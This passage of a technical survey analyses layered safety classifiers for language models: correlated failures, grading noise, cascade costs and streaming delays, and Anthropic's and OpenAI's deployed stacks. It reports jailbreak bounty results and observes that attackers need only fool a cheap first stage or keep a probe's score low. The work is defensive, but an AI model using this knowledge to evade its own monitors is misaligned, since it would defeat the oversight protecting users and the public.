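The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation vote can cause extra refusals because they change what the model and the other layers receive. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program. With the refusal-priming prompt alone, the model is more cautious but still answers. With the perturbation vote alone, a few altered copies of the question confuse the model, but most get an answer. With both, a more cautious model reads the garbled copies and may refuse most of them. If it does, the vote returns a refusal. The changed text also affects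 the probes, because they read the model's activations as it processes that text.

Alotaibi and Ahmed offer this general explanation but did not test which combinations caused the extra refusals. The guard model does not seem necessary for the extra refusals, since the stack without it still refused 82 of the 100 prompts, although its members had separately refused only 56.

The 83% figure comes from test prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, so it is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. The middle probe's threshold was meant to flag 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of these prompts. The full stack answered only two of 400 toxic-sounding but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, compared with about 40 predicted from separate tests. Llama-2 refused half of the matched prompts without any safeguard and all of them with the full stack, so its results gave no further information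 about interactions.

Layers can interfere with one another in more obvious ways. *The Price of Safety* (2026) combined four defences for AI agents that store information in a memory. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, one defence lost access to the memory and failed on every question. The crash made the fault easy to notice, and the researchers fixed it before their main tests. They warn that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result.

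### How noisy grading affects the results

All the attack success rates depend on deciding whether an answer is harmful. When Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated grader judged the same answer twice, its verdicts differed 4.7% of the time, so they had it judge each distinct answer five times and used the majority verdict. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader classified most of these as successful attacks, and counting them as failures would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

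One author then labelled 618 answers, a sample weighted towards difficult cases, without seeing the automated grader's verdicts. The author agreed with the majority only 56% of the time when the grader's five judgments were split, which is no better than chance, and 79% of the time when they were unanimous. The author labelled 494 of the answers harmful, compared with the grader's 402, so the reported success rates may be too low.

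*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the opposite problem, that automated graders tended to overstate attack success. It compared the graders with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy on attacked models was often close to chance. A difference in sampling helps reconcile the two findings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for answers that an automated grader had already marked as harmful, so it could find false successes but had little chance of finding missed ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed's sample contained both kinds of error, but only one person annotated it.

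Noise of this size can't explain the guard model's reduction from 74% to 3%, but it could easily hide or create differences of a few points between the other safeguards. Using the human labels where they existed raised attack success by at most 6 points for any safeguard. It also lowered the control φ from 0.62 to 0.59, but every pair without the guard model was still below the control, so the main conclusion about pairs did not change.

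The small set of behaviours is harder to correct for. All the harmful requests came from one benchmark, and each was a single message. The difficulty of those 100 behaviours explains much of the overlap between safeguards on Vicuna, so a different set could give a different φ. The safeguards might also behave differently with a current model, which would have stronger safety training and refuse different requests.

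### What changed from the first version

The first version reported φ values of 0.30 to 0.75 for the 15 pairs, all significantly above zero, and concluded that even very different safeguards fail together. Yang cites this range as the closest earlier measurement. The values came from a single run of the search and were compared only with zero, because there was no comparison against two runs on an unprotected model.

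Alotaibi and Ahmed also corrected two faults. One was that the searches against different safeguards had used the same sequence of random choices. If two safeguards neither blocked anything nor affected the search, both searches would try the same prompts in the same order and get the same results, apart from grading noise. The pair's φ would then be high only because the experiment had run one search twice. In the revision, each search has its own random choices.

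The first version's other fault was describing safeguards as failing on the same inputs, when each had faced prompts developed specifically against it. The data could show only that the same behaviours were reachable, which is the first of the three questions. The revision added the test with 800 shared prompts to answer the second.

The result for the six safeguards without the guard model reversed in the paper's revision. In the first version, results from separate attacks implied that 19% of the 100 behaviours would get through, but the search against the assembled stack found no working prompt for any of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded at the time that predictions from separate attacks were too pessimistic. In the revision, 57% got through, and the same kind of prediction was too optimistic.

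Different thresholds may explain part of the reversal. The first version set them on the same 100 harmless prompts it used to measure false refusals. When Alotaibi and Ahmed set them on separate data, the success rate of attacks against the token-anomaly check alone rose from 35% to 64%. The revised searches against safeguards also started from prompts that already worked on the unprotected model. The stack seemed impenetrable in August but let through more than half of all attacks in November, after both the thresholds and the experiment had changed.

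## What order and early exits do to cost and delay

A stack that runs every layer on every request uses most of its computation on harmless traffic. Early exits can avoid much of this work, but how much depends on whether the stack stops when a layer blocks a request or when a layer clears it.

### What each early exit saves

Take a stack of two layers that cost c₁ and c₂ per request. If it stops on block, the second layer runs on everything that the first one lets through. With b now standing for the share of traffic that the first layer blocks, the average cost of a request is

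c₁ + (1 − b)c₂.

If the stack stops on clear, the second layer runs only on the share e that the first one escalates, and the average cost is

c₁ + ec₂.

Suppose the first layer costs 1 unit per request and the second costs 10, so running both costs 11. If the first layer blocks 0.1% of requests, stopping on block reduces the average cost to 10.99. If it clears 95% of requests and escalates the other 5% to the second layer, stopping on clear reduces the average cost to 1.5.

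One flag settles a request under a veto rule, and one clearance settles it under a confirm rule. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, only the confirm rule settles most requests early. The large saving therefore comes from not running the stronger layer on most traffic, including any harmful requests that the first layer wrongly cleared. An operator who wants the veto rule's lower miss rate has to run both layers on almost everything.

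Stopping at the first block saves more when blocks are common, such as during a flood of attacks. It can also reduce the language model's own computation. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that checks answers as the model writes them. On five benchmarks, the guard stopped unsafe answers after 5% to 27% of their tokens on average, saving 64 to 451 tokens each. But if only one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, even a saving of 451 tokens averages less than half a token across all answers.

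In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use the stop-on-clear formula to estimate the compute used by cascades that detect requests about biological weapons. They set e to the share of harmless examples that reach the second stage, assuming that harmful requests are too rare to affect the total. The best cascades use less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the largest classifier on everything, with little loss of accuracy. Some were slightly more accurate than the largest classifier alone, probably because the first stage cleared harmless requests that the largest classifier would have flagged. These results come from fixed test data, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker only has to fool the weaker first stage, because requests it clears never reach the stronger second stage.

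The first stage runs on all traffic, so a cascade costs at least c₁ per input. It is cheaper than the second stage alone only if c₁ is less than (1 − e)c₂. In one cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first stage cost about a third as much per input as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so it accounted for about 77% of the total cost. A cheaper first stage could therefore have saved much more than escalating less.

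### Which layer should run first

In a stack that stops on block, the order of the layers affects the cost. Suppose that two layers cost c₁ and c₂ and block shares b₁ and b₂ of traffic, and that each blocks the same share of whatever reaches it, regardless of order. Running layer 1 first costs c₁ + c₂ − b₁c₂ on average, and running layer 2 first costs c₁ + c₂ − b₂c₁. Layer 1 should therefore go first if b₁c₂ is greater than b₂c₁, or equivalently if

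c₁/b₁ < c₂/b₂.

Each ratio is the cost of a layer per request it blocks. In a longer stack, swapping two adjacent layers doesn't affect the others, because earlier layers have already run and later ones receive whatever both let through. Any stack that isn't sorted by this ratio, lowest first, therefore contains two adjacent layers that would cost less if swapped. Repeating such swaps produces the lowest-cost order. *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026) proves the rule this way.

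Putting the cheapest layer first can raise the average cost. Suppose layer 1 costs 1 unit and blocks 1% of traffic, while layer 2 costs 2 units and blocks 10%. Cost divided by the fraction of traffic blocked is 100 for layer 1 and 20 for layer 2. Running layer 2 first costs 2.9 units on average, compared with 2.98 with layer 1 first.

As in this example, the difference is usually small unless layers block a lot of traffic. Paranjape and colleagues simulated stacks of 50 filters that each blocked up to 60% of items. In all 500 runs, the sorted order cost the least of the three they compared. On a service where no layer blocks more than 0.1% of traffic, choosing the best order for two layers saves at most 0.1% of the cost of the layer that runs second.

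By the same argument, a stack that stops on clear should first run the layer with the lowest ratio of cost to the share of traffic it clears. If every layer clears at least 90% of traffic, these ratios are close to the costs, so the cheapest layer should nearly always go first. This is why escalation cascades start with a probe or a small model.

### Ordering layers that overlap

The rule's independence assumption requires layer 2 to block the same share of traffic whether or not layer 1 has already filtered it. Two good guard models fail this condition even if their errors are independent, because both block most harmful requests, so the first leaves few for the second to block.

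Database researchers met this problem when filtering continuous streams of data, such as records of network traffic. In *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters*, Babu, Motwani and colleagues (2004) propose a greedy method. It starts with the filter that removes the most items per unit of processing time, then repeatedly picks the one that removes the most of the remaining items per unit of time. In their worked example, three orders of the same four filters needed 20, 18 and 16 lookups to process the same eight items.

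Suppose three guardrail layers cost the same to run and, on their own, would block 100, 90 and 50 of 1,000 requests. The second layer blocks only requests that the first also blocks, while the third blocks entirely different ones. Running the layers in order of their individual block rates takes 1,000 + 900 + 900 = 2,800 checks. The greedy method runs the third layer before the second because it blocks more of the remaining requests, which reduces the total to 1,000 + 900 + 850 = 2,750.

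*The pipelined set cover problem* (Munagala, Babu and colleagues, 2005) describes the general task as covering a collection of items with sets applied one after another, each removing the items it covers. Finding the order that takes the least processing is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Babu and colleagues show that the greedy order takes at most a small constant multiple of that minimum. With only three or four layers, an operator could try every order on logged traffic.

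Those logs need to show how the layers overlap, but a stack that stops on block never runs the later layers on blocked requests. Babu and colleagues run a random sample of dropped items through the remaining filters anyway and record which ones would also have dropped them. They keep only recent samples, since the best order can change with the traffic. If a stack stops on clear, an operator could similarly send a random sample of cleared requests to the second stage to find some of what the first stage misses.

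### When order changes the decisions

If every layer gives a fixed verdict on the same input, order affects cost and delay but not error rates, because neither the veto rule nor the confirm rule depends on which layer runs first. This is still true with early exits, as long as each layer keeps its own threshold.

The order of layers can change the decisions when a layer alters the input. For example, if one layer decodes encoded text and another looks for forbidden words, the second can match the encoded words only if it runs after the first. Similarly, a layer that adds instructions to the prompt, such as the refusal-priming prompt in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, can change the answer that an output check receives.

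### Delay in series and in parallel

Running checks in series adds their delays together, but if they run in parallel the user waits only for the slowest. Three checks that take 30, 70 and 200 milliseconds (ms) add 300 ms in series and 200 ms in parallel.

Running checks in parallel loses the savings from early exits, because every check starts before any has finished. This hardly matters for a veto stack on ordinary traffic, where stopping at the first block saves little. An escalation cascade has to run in series, because the first stage's output determines which requests go to the second. If the first stage takes 5 ms, the second takes 500 ms and 5% of requests are escalated, the average delay is 30 ms, but the delay for escalated requests is 505 ms.

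The average delay can hide how long a stage takes on the few queries that need it. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a privacy filter that replaces personal details in a request before sending it to a language model. Its most thorough stage added an average of 0.47 ms per query, but only 2.1% of queries needed it. If it ran only on those, it took about 22 ms each time.

The delay from a single check also varies between requests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a guard that looks for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions over several queries. It took 33 ms on average, but one query in 100 took at least 99 ms. If three such checks ran in parallel and their slow cases were independent, about 3% of requests would wait at least that long.

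An input check can also run while the language model starts on its answer, with the service holding the text until the check passes. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model took 104 ms to produce its first token after a 1,000-token prompt and 25 ms after a 128-token prompt. An input check that took 70 ms would add no delay with the longer prompt, because it would finish before the first token was ready, but it would add 45 ms with the shorter one. If the model can send emails or run commands, the service has to hold back those actions too.

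Running a check alongside the model still takes extra computing resources. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which studies models that process encrypted text, ran Llama Guard at the same time as the main model. The check added no delay, but as a separate program it needed a second graphics processor (GPU) and about 140 gigabytes of extra memory. Running both at once also wastes some of the language model's work whenever the input check blocks a request, although little is wasted if blocks are rare.

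### How long guard models take

In recent tests, most guard models took between about 10 and 350 ms per input. The fastest are small classifiers that return only a label. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) lists several, all timed on an Nvidia H100 GPU. *RealGuard* (2026) timed plain classifiers of three sizes, and *BabelSafe* (2026) timed larger guards on multilingual safety benchmarks.

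| Guard | Average delay per input | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 9 ms | *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* |
| DuoGuard | 16 ms | *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* |
| Plain classifier, 1 billion parameters | 29 ms | *RealGuard* |
| Plain classifier, 8 billion parameters | 68 ms | *RealGuard* |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 111 ms | *BabelSafe* |
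| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | 279 ms | *BabelSafe* |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion parameters | 330 ms | *BabelSafe* |

The rows come from different hardware, software and inputs, so small differences between them mean little. Writing text also adds delay. In *RealGuard*, writing an explanation of a verdict added 218 to 245 ms. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites an earlier test in which unrestricted reasoning increased a guard's delay by 171%, compared with 35% when reasoning was limited to one sentence.

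Some published times measure throughput instead of delay. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports 7.4 ms per prompt for Llama Guard 4, about a fortieth of the *BabelSafe* figure. It submitted all its test prompts as one batch, which lets the GPU work on many at once. That figure helps estimate how many GPUs a service needs, but a user who sends one request will wait longer than 7.4 ms.

### Checking an answer while it streams

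Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it, so an output check has to hold text back or risk releasing part of a harmful answer. Holding back the whole answer is the safest choice but the slowest. The average answer in Yu and colleagues' tests was 160 tokens long, which would take four seconds to write at 40 tokens a second. The user would see nothing for those four seconds, plus the 36 ms that the check took.

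Yu and colleagues' guard instead checks the answer in chunks of about one sentence. While the guard checks one chunk, the model writes the next into a hidden buffer, and the user sees only text that has passed. The average answer had 16 chunks. They replayed recorded answers at several writing speeds to estimate how much each arrangement would add to the total time:

| Arrangement | Added time per answer |
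|---|---|
| One check after the whole answer | 36 ms |
| Model pauses for a check after each chunk | 576 ms |
| Model writes the next chunk during each check, 20–160 tokens a second | 36 ms |
| Model writes the next chunk during each check, 320 tokens a second | 102.5 ms |

At 160 tokens a second, a 10-token chunk takes 62.5 ms to write, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes chunks faster than the guard can check them, so it has to wait. These figures leave out the wait for the first chunk. At 40 tokens a second, the first text would appear about 286 ms after the model starts writing, instead of 25 ms.

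Wei and colleagues hold back each token until their detector, which reads the model's activations, has checked it. This avoids the wait for a whole sentence, but the model can't generate more tokens during the check. With a 1,000-token prompt, the first token took 127 ms instead of 104. The check added about 2.3 ms per token, so an answer of 1,024 tokens took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3, an increase of 12.4%.

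A service can also release text without waiting for the guard and cut the answer off when the guard flags it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many extra tokens get out during the final check. If a check takes r ms and the model writes a token every g ms, the number is r/g, rounded up, minus one. A 25 ms check on a model that takes 10 ms per token would release two extra tokens. In the paper's tests, its own guards took 2.4 to 9.5 ms per check and the two models took 9.8 and 99.2 ms per token, so on average no extra tokens would get out.

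A fast check doesn't help if the guard flags the harm too late. Kavumba and colleagues trained their guard to flag text early by predicting whether an answer is likely to become harmful. On 813 unsafe answers, their largest version flagged 92.6% by the end of the sentence that human annotators had marked as unsafe, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. Some of the answers flagged on time would still have exposed most of that sentence. An operator might accept this for a mildly offensive reply, but if a single sentence could contain a dangerous instruction, the service needs to hold the text back.

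### Repeated checks in one conversation

Each check of a conversation is another chance for a false positive. If a check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless inputs and a conversation goes through 50 independent checks, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. With 1,024 such checks, one per token, the chance would be 64%.

Checks on the same conversation are not independent, because each one judges mostly the same text as the one before. If a harmless conversation is about a topic the guard tends to flag, many of its checks may produce false positives, while other conversations pass every check. With 50 checks per conversation and a 0.1% false positive rate per check, the guard could flag between 0.1% and 5% of harmless conversations.

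The operator therefore has to set the threshold for the whole conversation. Dividing the false positive budget equally, as with veto layers, would allow each of 50 checks a false positive rate of only 0.002%. If the checks overlap heavily, that threshold is stricter than necessary and causes extra misses. A better method is to replay a large sample of ordinary conversations, record the highest score from each, and choose a threshold that only 0.1% of those scores exceed. This accounts for the overlap without the operator having to estimate it. The sample needs to include long conversations in realistic numbers, since they have more chances to produce a high score.

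Wei and colleagues found that checking an answer repeatedly can greatly lower a detector's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct. On one dataset, a detector called SIREN, which was not designed for streaming, scored 78.9 when it judged only complete answers, but 55.9 when a flag at any point in the answer counted. Wei and colleagues' own detector, which was trained for streaming, scored 83.9 and 85.9 respectively.

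Much of the difference comes from training. Datasets usually label whole answers, so a developer may mark every token of a harmful answer as harmful, even an innocent opening such as "Sure, here is". The detector then learns to flag such openings. When Wei and colleagues trained their detector this way, it wrongly flagged 137 harmless answers at some point and missed 10 harmful ones. When they gradually adjusted the labels to reflect where the risk seemed to rise, it wrongly flagged 38 and missed 31.

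Repeated checks also add to cost and delay. If a guard rereads the whole conversation after each of 50 equally long turns, it processes 1,275 turns' worth of text instead of 50. Storing the computation for earlier text avoids most of this, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* does so to check answers as the model writes them. In an escalation cascade, if each check independently had a 5% chance of escalation, 92% of conversations would reach the slower second stage at least once in 50 checks, though that stage would run on only 5% of checks.

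To reduce false positives from brief spikes in the score, a service can average the score over several tokens, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* does, or block only after two flags in a row, as Kavumba and colleagues do. Requiring two in a row would nearly eliminate false positives if they were independent, but neighbouring checks tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit is smaller. Waiting for the second flag also delays blocking by one check, so the service has to hold back more text or let more of a harmful answer out.

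## A deployed cascade: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of classifier stacks built for real traffic. The first design, from 2025, paired an input check with an output check. The second, from January 2026, is an escalation cascade that starts with a probe. Both aim to stop people from using Anthropic's Claude models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

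### The 2025 pair

To train the classifiers, Anthropic staff first write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining school chemistry is allowed, but helping someone buy restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers of each kind, and software translates them, rephrases them or puts them into known jailbreaks. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can change the list and generate new training data.

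*Constitutional Classifiers* describes two classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. One checked only the request, while the other checked only the answer, predicting after each token whether the complete answer would be harmful. Either could block, so the pair followed a veto rule. Anthropic chose the two thresholds together to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping the whole system's false positives within fixed limits.

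The classifiers cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased compute by 23.7% and, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

An earlier, much stricter prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic asked outsiders to attack this prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks matter because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that independence, because whatever works on one question tends to work on the rest.

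In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of testing, none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One seemed to, but only because a software error released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The later version, which has a far lower refusal rate, did not go through the same test.

Anthropic replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts to see what each part of the prototype contributed. With only Claude's own refusals, 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier, though attackers could not adapt their prompts during the replay.

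### Judging the whole exchange

A request and an answer can each look harmless alone but be harmful together, so two classifiers that each checked only half the exchange could both let it through. The layers would fail together because neither has the full exchange as context, and making either classifier more accurate on its own half would not fully solve the problem.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 paper, replaces the pair with one exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, as an input classifier would. Then, while Claude writes its answer, it checks each new batch of tokens together with the request and everything written so far. Anthropic found that its existing input classifier could do this without special training.

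Anthropic compared the designs by again paying people to attack them, this time with eight test questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the pair and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Four attacks on the pair answered all eight questions, and attackers reported that each took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack on the exchange classifier answered all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

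The two systems guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic considers this unimportant because its earlier work suggested that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. Two vulnerabilities are also too few to estimate a rate precisely.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the separate input and output classifiers it replaced, because a model the size of Haiku now had to read every answer as well as every prompt. A smaller model had previously read the answers.

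### A cheaper first stage

Anthropic's next version put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller classifier was about a third of the larger one's size and cost. It checked all traffic and escalated about 10% to the larger classifier, which decided whether to block, so the cascade used a confirm rule.

A false positive at the first stage led to a second check instead of a refusal, so Anthropic could set that stage's threshold low. It chose one that flagged the vast majority of attacks in its internal test data.

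The 77% share of compute that the paper gives for the first stage matches the formula for a stack that stops on clear. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per input, the first uses 1/3. A tenth of inputs reach the second stage, so the average total is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.433, and the first stage's share is 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%.

By the same formula, the cascade should use 2.3 times less compute than running the second stage on everything. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier. But the second stage alone already used three times less than that classifier, because of a newer model and more efficient software, which leaves a factor of only 1.8 for the cascade. The paper's inputs are approximate, which may explain the gap between 1.8 and 2.3. With either figure, the newer model and software saved more compute than the cascade did.

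Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No attack in the bounty programme drew out answers to all eight questions that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, according to a footnote, expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme therefore missed weaknesses that more skilled or better equipped attackers could find.

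### The production version, step by step

The final design keeps the two stages but uses a probe as the first. Anthropic built it to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The probe scores each token as Claude processes the conversation and writes its answer. The paper estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

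**Smoothing.** To reduce the effect of brief spikes in the score, the system uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens. In an invented example, each new score counts for 10% of the average, the average stands at −4, and the system escalates anything above 0. One token scoring 6 raises the average only to −3, but five in a row raise it to about 0.1 and trigger escalation. This kind of average also needs only one stored number per conversation.

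**Escalation.** When the smoothed score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier, a separate model that reads the text. This classifier is also fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic reached this stage.

**The final score.** The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both are logits, where 0 means harm is as likely as not and higher numbers mean it is more likely. The service refuses if the final score is high enough.

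Anthropic tried this in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, classifying real traffic without affecting what users saw. The system escalated 5.5% of queries and would have refused 0.05%, or about one in every 110 escalated.

Because the probe was trained on labels for whole exchanges, it could have learned to flag innocent openings, a problem Wei and colleagues also met. Anthropic therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. Training then penalized the probe very little for rating the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. On recorded attacks, combining this weighting with smoothing worked better than using either alone.

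### Why this is not a pure confirm rule

After Anthropic's system escalates an exchange, it combines the probe's score with the classifier's, giving the probe's slightly more weight. Under a confirm rule, the second stage alone would decide the outcome.

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives an escalated exchange a score of 4 and the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, and the system blocks it. A confirm rule would have let it through, because the classifier rated it as probably harmless. The system can also pass an exchange that a confirm rule would have blocked. If the escalation threshold is low enough to escalate an exchange that the probe scores at −2, and the classifier gives it 2, the final score is −0.2 and the exchange passes.

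For escalated exchanges, then, the system averages scores, with the advantages and risks that averaging has in any stack.

The system still skips the later stages when the first stage clears an exchange, so, as Cunningham and colleagues warned, an attacker may need to fool only that first stage. But Anthropic's probe keeps scoring while Claude writes and can escalate an exchange that passed at the start, so an attacker has to keep the score low throughout the response.

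### Why a probe helped more than another classifier

Anthropic could have paired its external classifier with a second external classifier instead. It compared the options on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had attacked its systems. It held every classifier and combination to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. In Karne's test, this kind of adjustment erased the benefit of every veto pair.

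The probe alone let through fewer attacks than the smaller external classifier and almost as few as the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked substantially better than using either alone. Pairing the two external classifiers helped only modestly, although it took more compute.

The likely reason is that the probe's errors were less like the larger classifier's. Anthropic measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two classifiers order the same exchanges from least to most suspicious. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The probe's correlation with the larger classifier was lower than the correlation between the two external classifiers.

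This is surprising because the probe could easily have learned the external classifiers' mistakes. It was trained on a quarter of the same synthetic data, with labels from another Constitutional Classifier. But its input was the guarded model's activations instead of the text alone. The result therefore supports the idea that adding a different kind of layer can help even when the layers share training data.

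Rank correlation, unlike φ between miss records, covers the whole ranking, including attacks that both classifiers catch easily. Two classifiers could rank the easy attacks differently and still miss the same few hard ones. The combination let fewer attacks through at the same refusal rate, which is better evidence that the classifiers miss different attacks.

Even that result may somewhat overstate performance. Anthropic chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks it tested them on, although equal weights did nearly as well for the pairs with a probe. The attackers had also been targeting other systems, so none of the attacks was designed to fool this probe. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

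In a summary for general readers, Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. Google's tests of its own probes, described below, give some reason to doubt this.

### Four systems compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four designs on compute, vulnerabilities and refusals. Compute covers only the classifiers and is relative to the pair.

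| System | Classifier compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 (13 found) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 (2 found) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 (5 found) | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5% | 0.00505 (1 found) | 0.050% |

The compute figures are the easiest to check. The probe uses almost no compute, so the production version uses roughly 5.5% of the compute needed to run the external classifier on everything. The two-stage cascade used 43.3% by the earlier calculation, or 7.9 times as much, which matches the ratio of 27.8 to 3.5 in the table.

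The vulnerability rates fall from row to row, but the last rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work. That attack took 30 hours to find, and nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak. The guarded model was also different in three of the four rows, the classifiers came from newer models, and for the last two systems Anthropic replaced half of the test questions and raised the rewards for universal attacks. The table shows that the later systems as a whole were less vulnerable, but it doesn't show how much each design change contributed.

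The production version had a lower refusal rate than the original pair but a higher one than the two designs in between. Anthropic may also have measured these figures differently. The appendix describes refusal rates from the first week after deployment, whereas the production version's 0.05% comes from the month-long shadow deployment.

These percentages can't be compared with the 0.38 in the 2025 paper, which was the rise in the share of conversations with a refusal, in a sample of 5,000. The table gives the share of individual queries refused. A conversation can contain many queries, any of which may be refused, so the same system would usually have a higher rate per conversation. Anthropic nevertheless compares the two and reports an 87% drop in refusals. Within the table, the drop from the pair to the production version is about 32%.

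The compute figures in Anthropic's summary also have different baselines. Anthropic reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, while the first generation added 23.7% to the compute needed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that takes more compute to run. The 3.5% in the table avoids this problem because it compares the classifiers directly.

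### OpenAI's topic filter and safety reasoner

OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier mainly checks a conversation's topic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), fast classifiers detect whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Some read text and others read the model's activations, and a flag from any of them triggers the next tier. The second tier is a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to identify which threat category, if any, an answer falls into. It blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

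This design combines both rules. Its first tier is a veto stack whose flags lead to escalation, and the two tiers together follow a confirm rule. Unlike Anthropic's system, the design leaves the final decision to the second tier alone.

Filtering by topic may be more secure than filtering for harm. An attacker who makes a dangerous biology question look innocent hasn't necessarily made it look unrelated to biology, so the question may still reach the reasoner. But filtering by topic is more expensive, because a topic filter that works properly escalates every harmless question from a biology student, while a filter for harm would clear most of them. The share of traffic that the first tier can handle alone therefore depends on how much of the traffic concerns the monitored subjects, even if attacks are rare.

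For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a check while the model writes. If activation classifiers detect a pattern suggesting that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block or resume it. A false alarm from the activation classifiers therefore only delays the answer if the second check is correct. OpenAI first deployed these classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and has to train them separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

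SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested the safeguarded versions of two OpenAI models on requests that it had sorted into harmful and harmless:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

The newer model refused 16.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests, but it also wrongly refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. These figures measure the whole service, because they count the model's own refusals and evasive answers as well as blocks by the monitors. The harmless requests were test questions about biology, so the 4.7% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, which was measured on ordinary traffic. The 17.1% of harmful requests that Astra didn't refuse isn't an attack success rate, because SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment that such answers vary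 considerably in risk.

OpenAI's other figures cover single layers or narrower tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measures the model's trained refusals. In similar tests in the system card, the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, which explains some of the older models' weakness. On biology prompts that OpenAI classes as severe, Astra's own responses were safe 99.8% of the time, well above the rate SecureBio found for the full service on a different set of requests.

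In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports an early result that its safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts written by people attempting six tasks related to new biological threats. It also says that it trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". That is a sensible response to shared training data, but the same inputs could still be hard for both layers, so only a count of their joint misses would show whether separate training worked.

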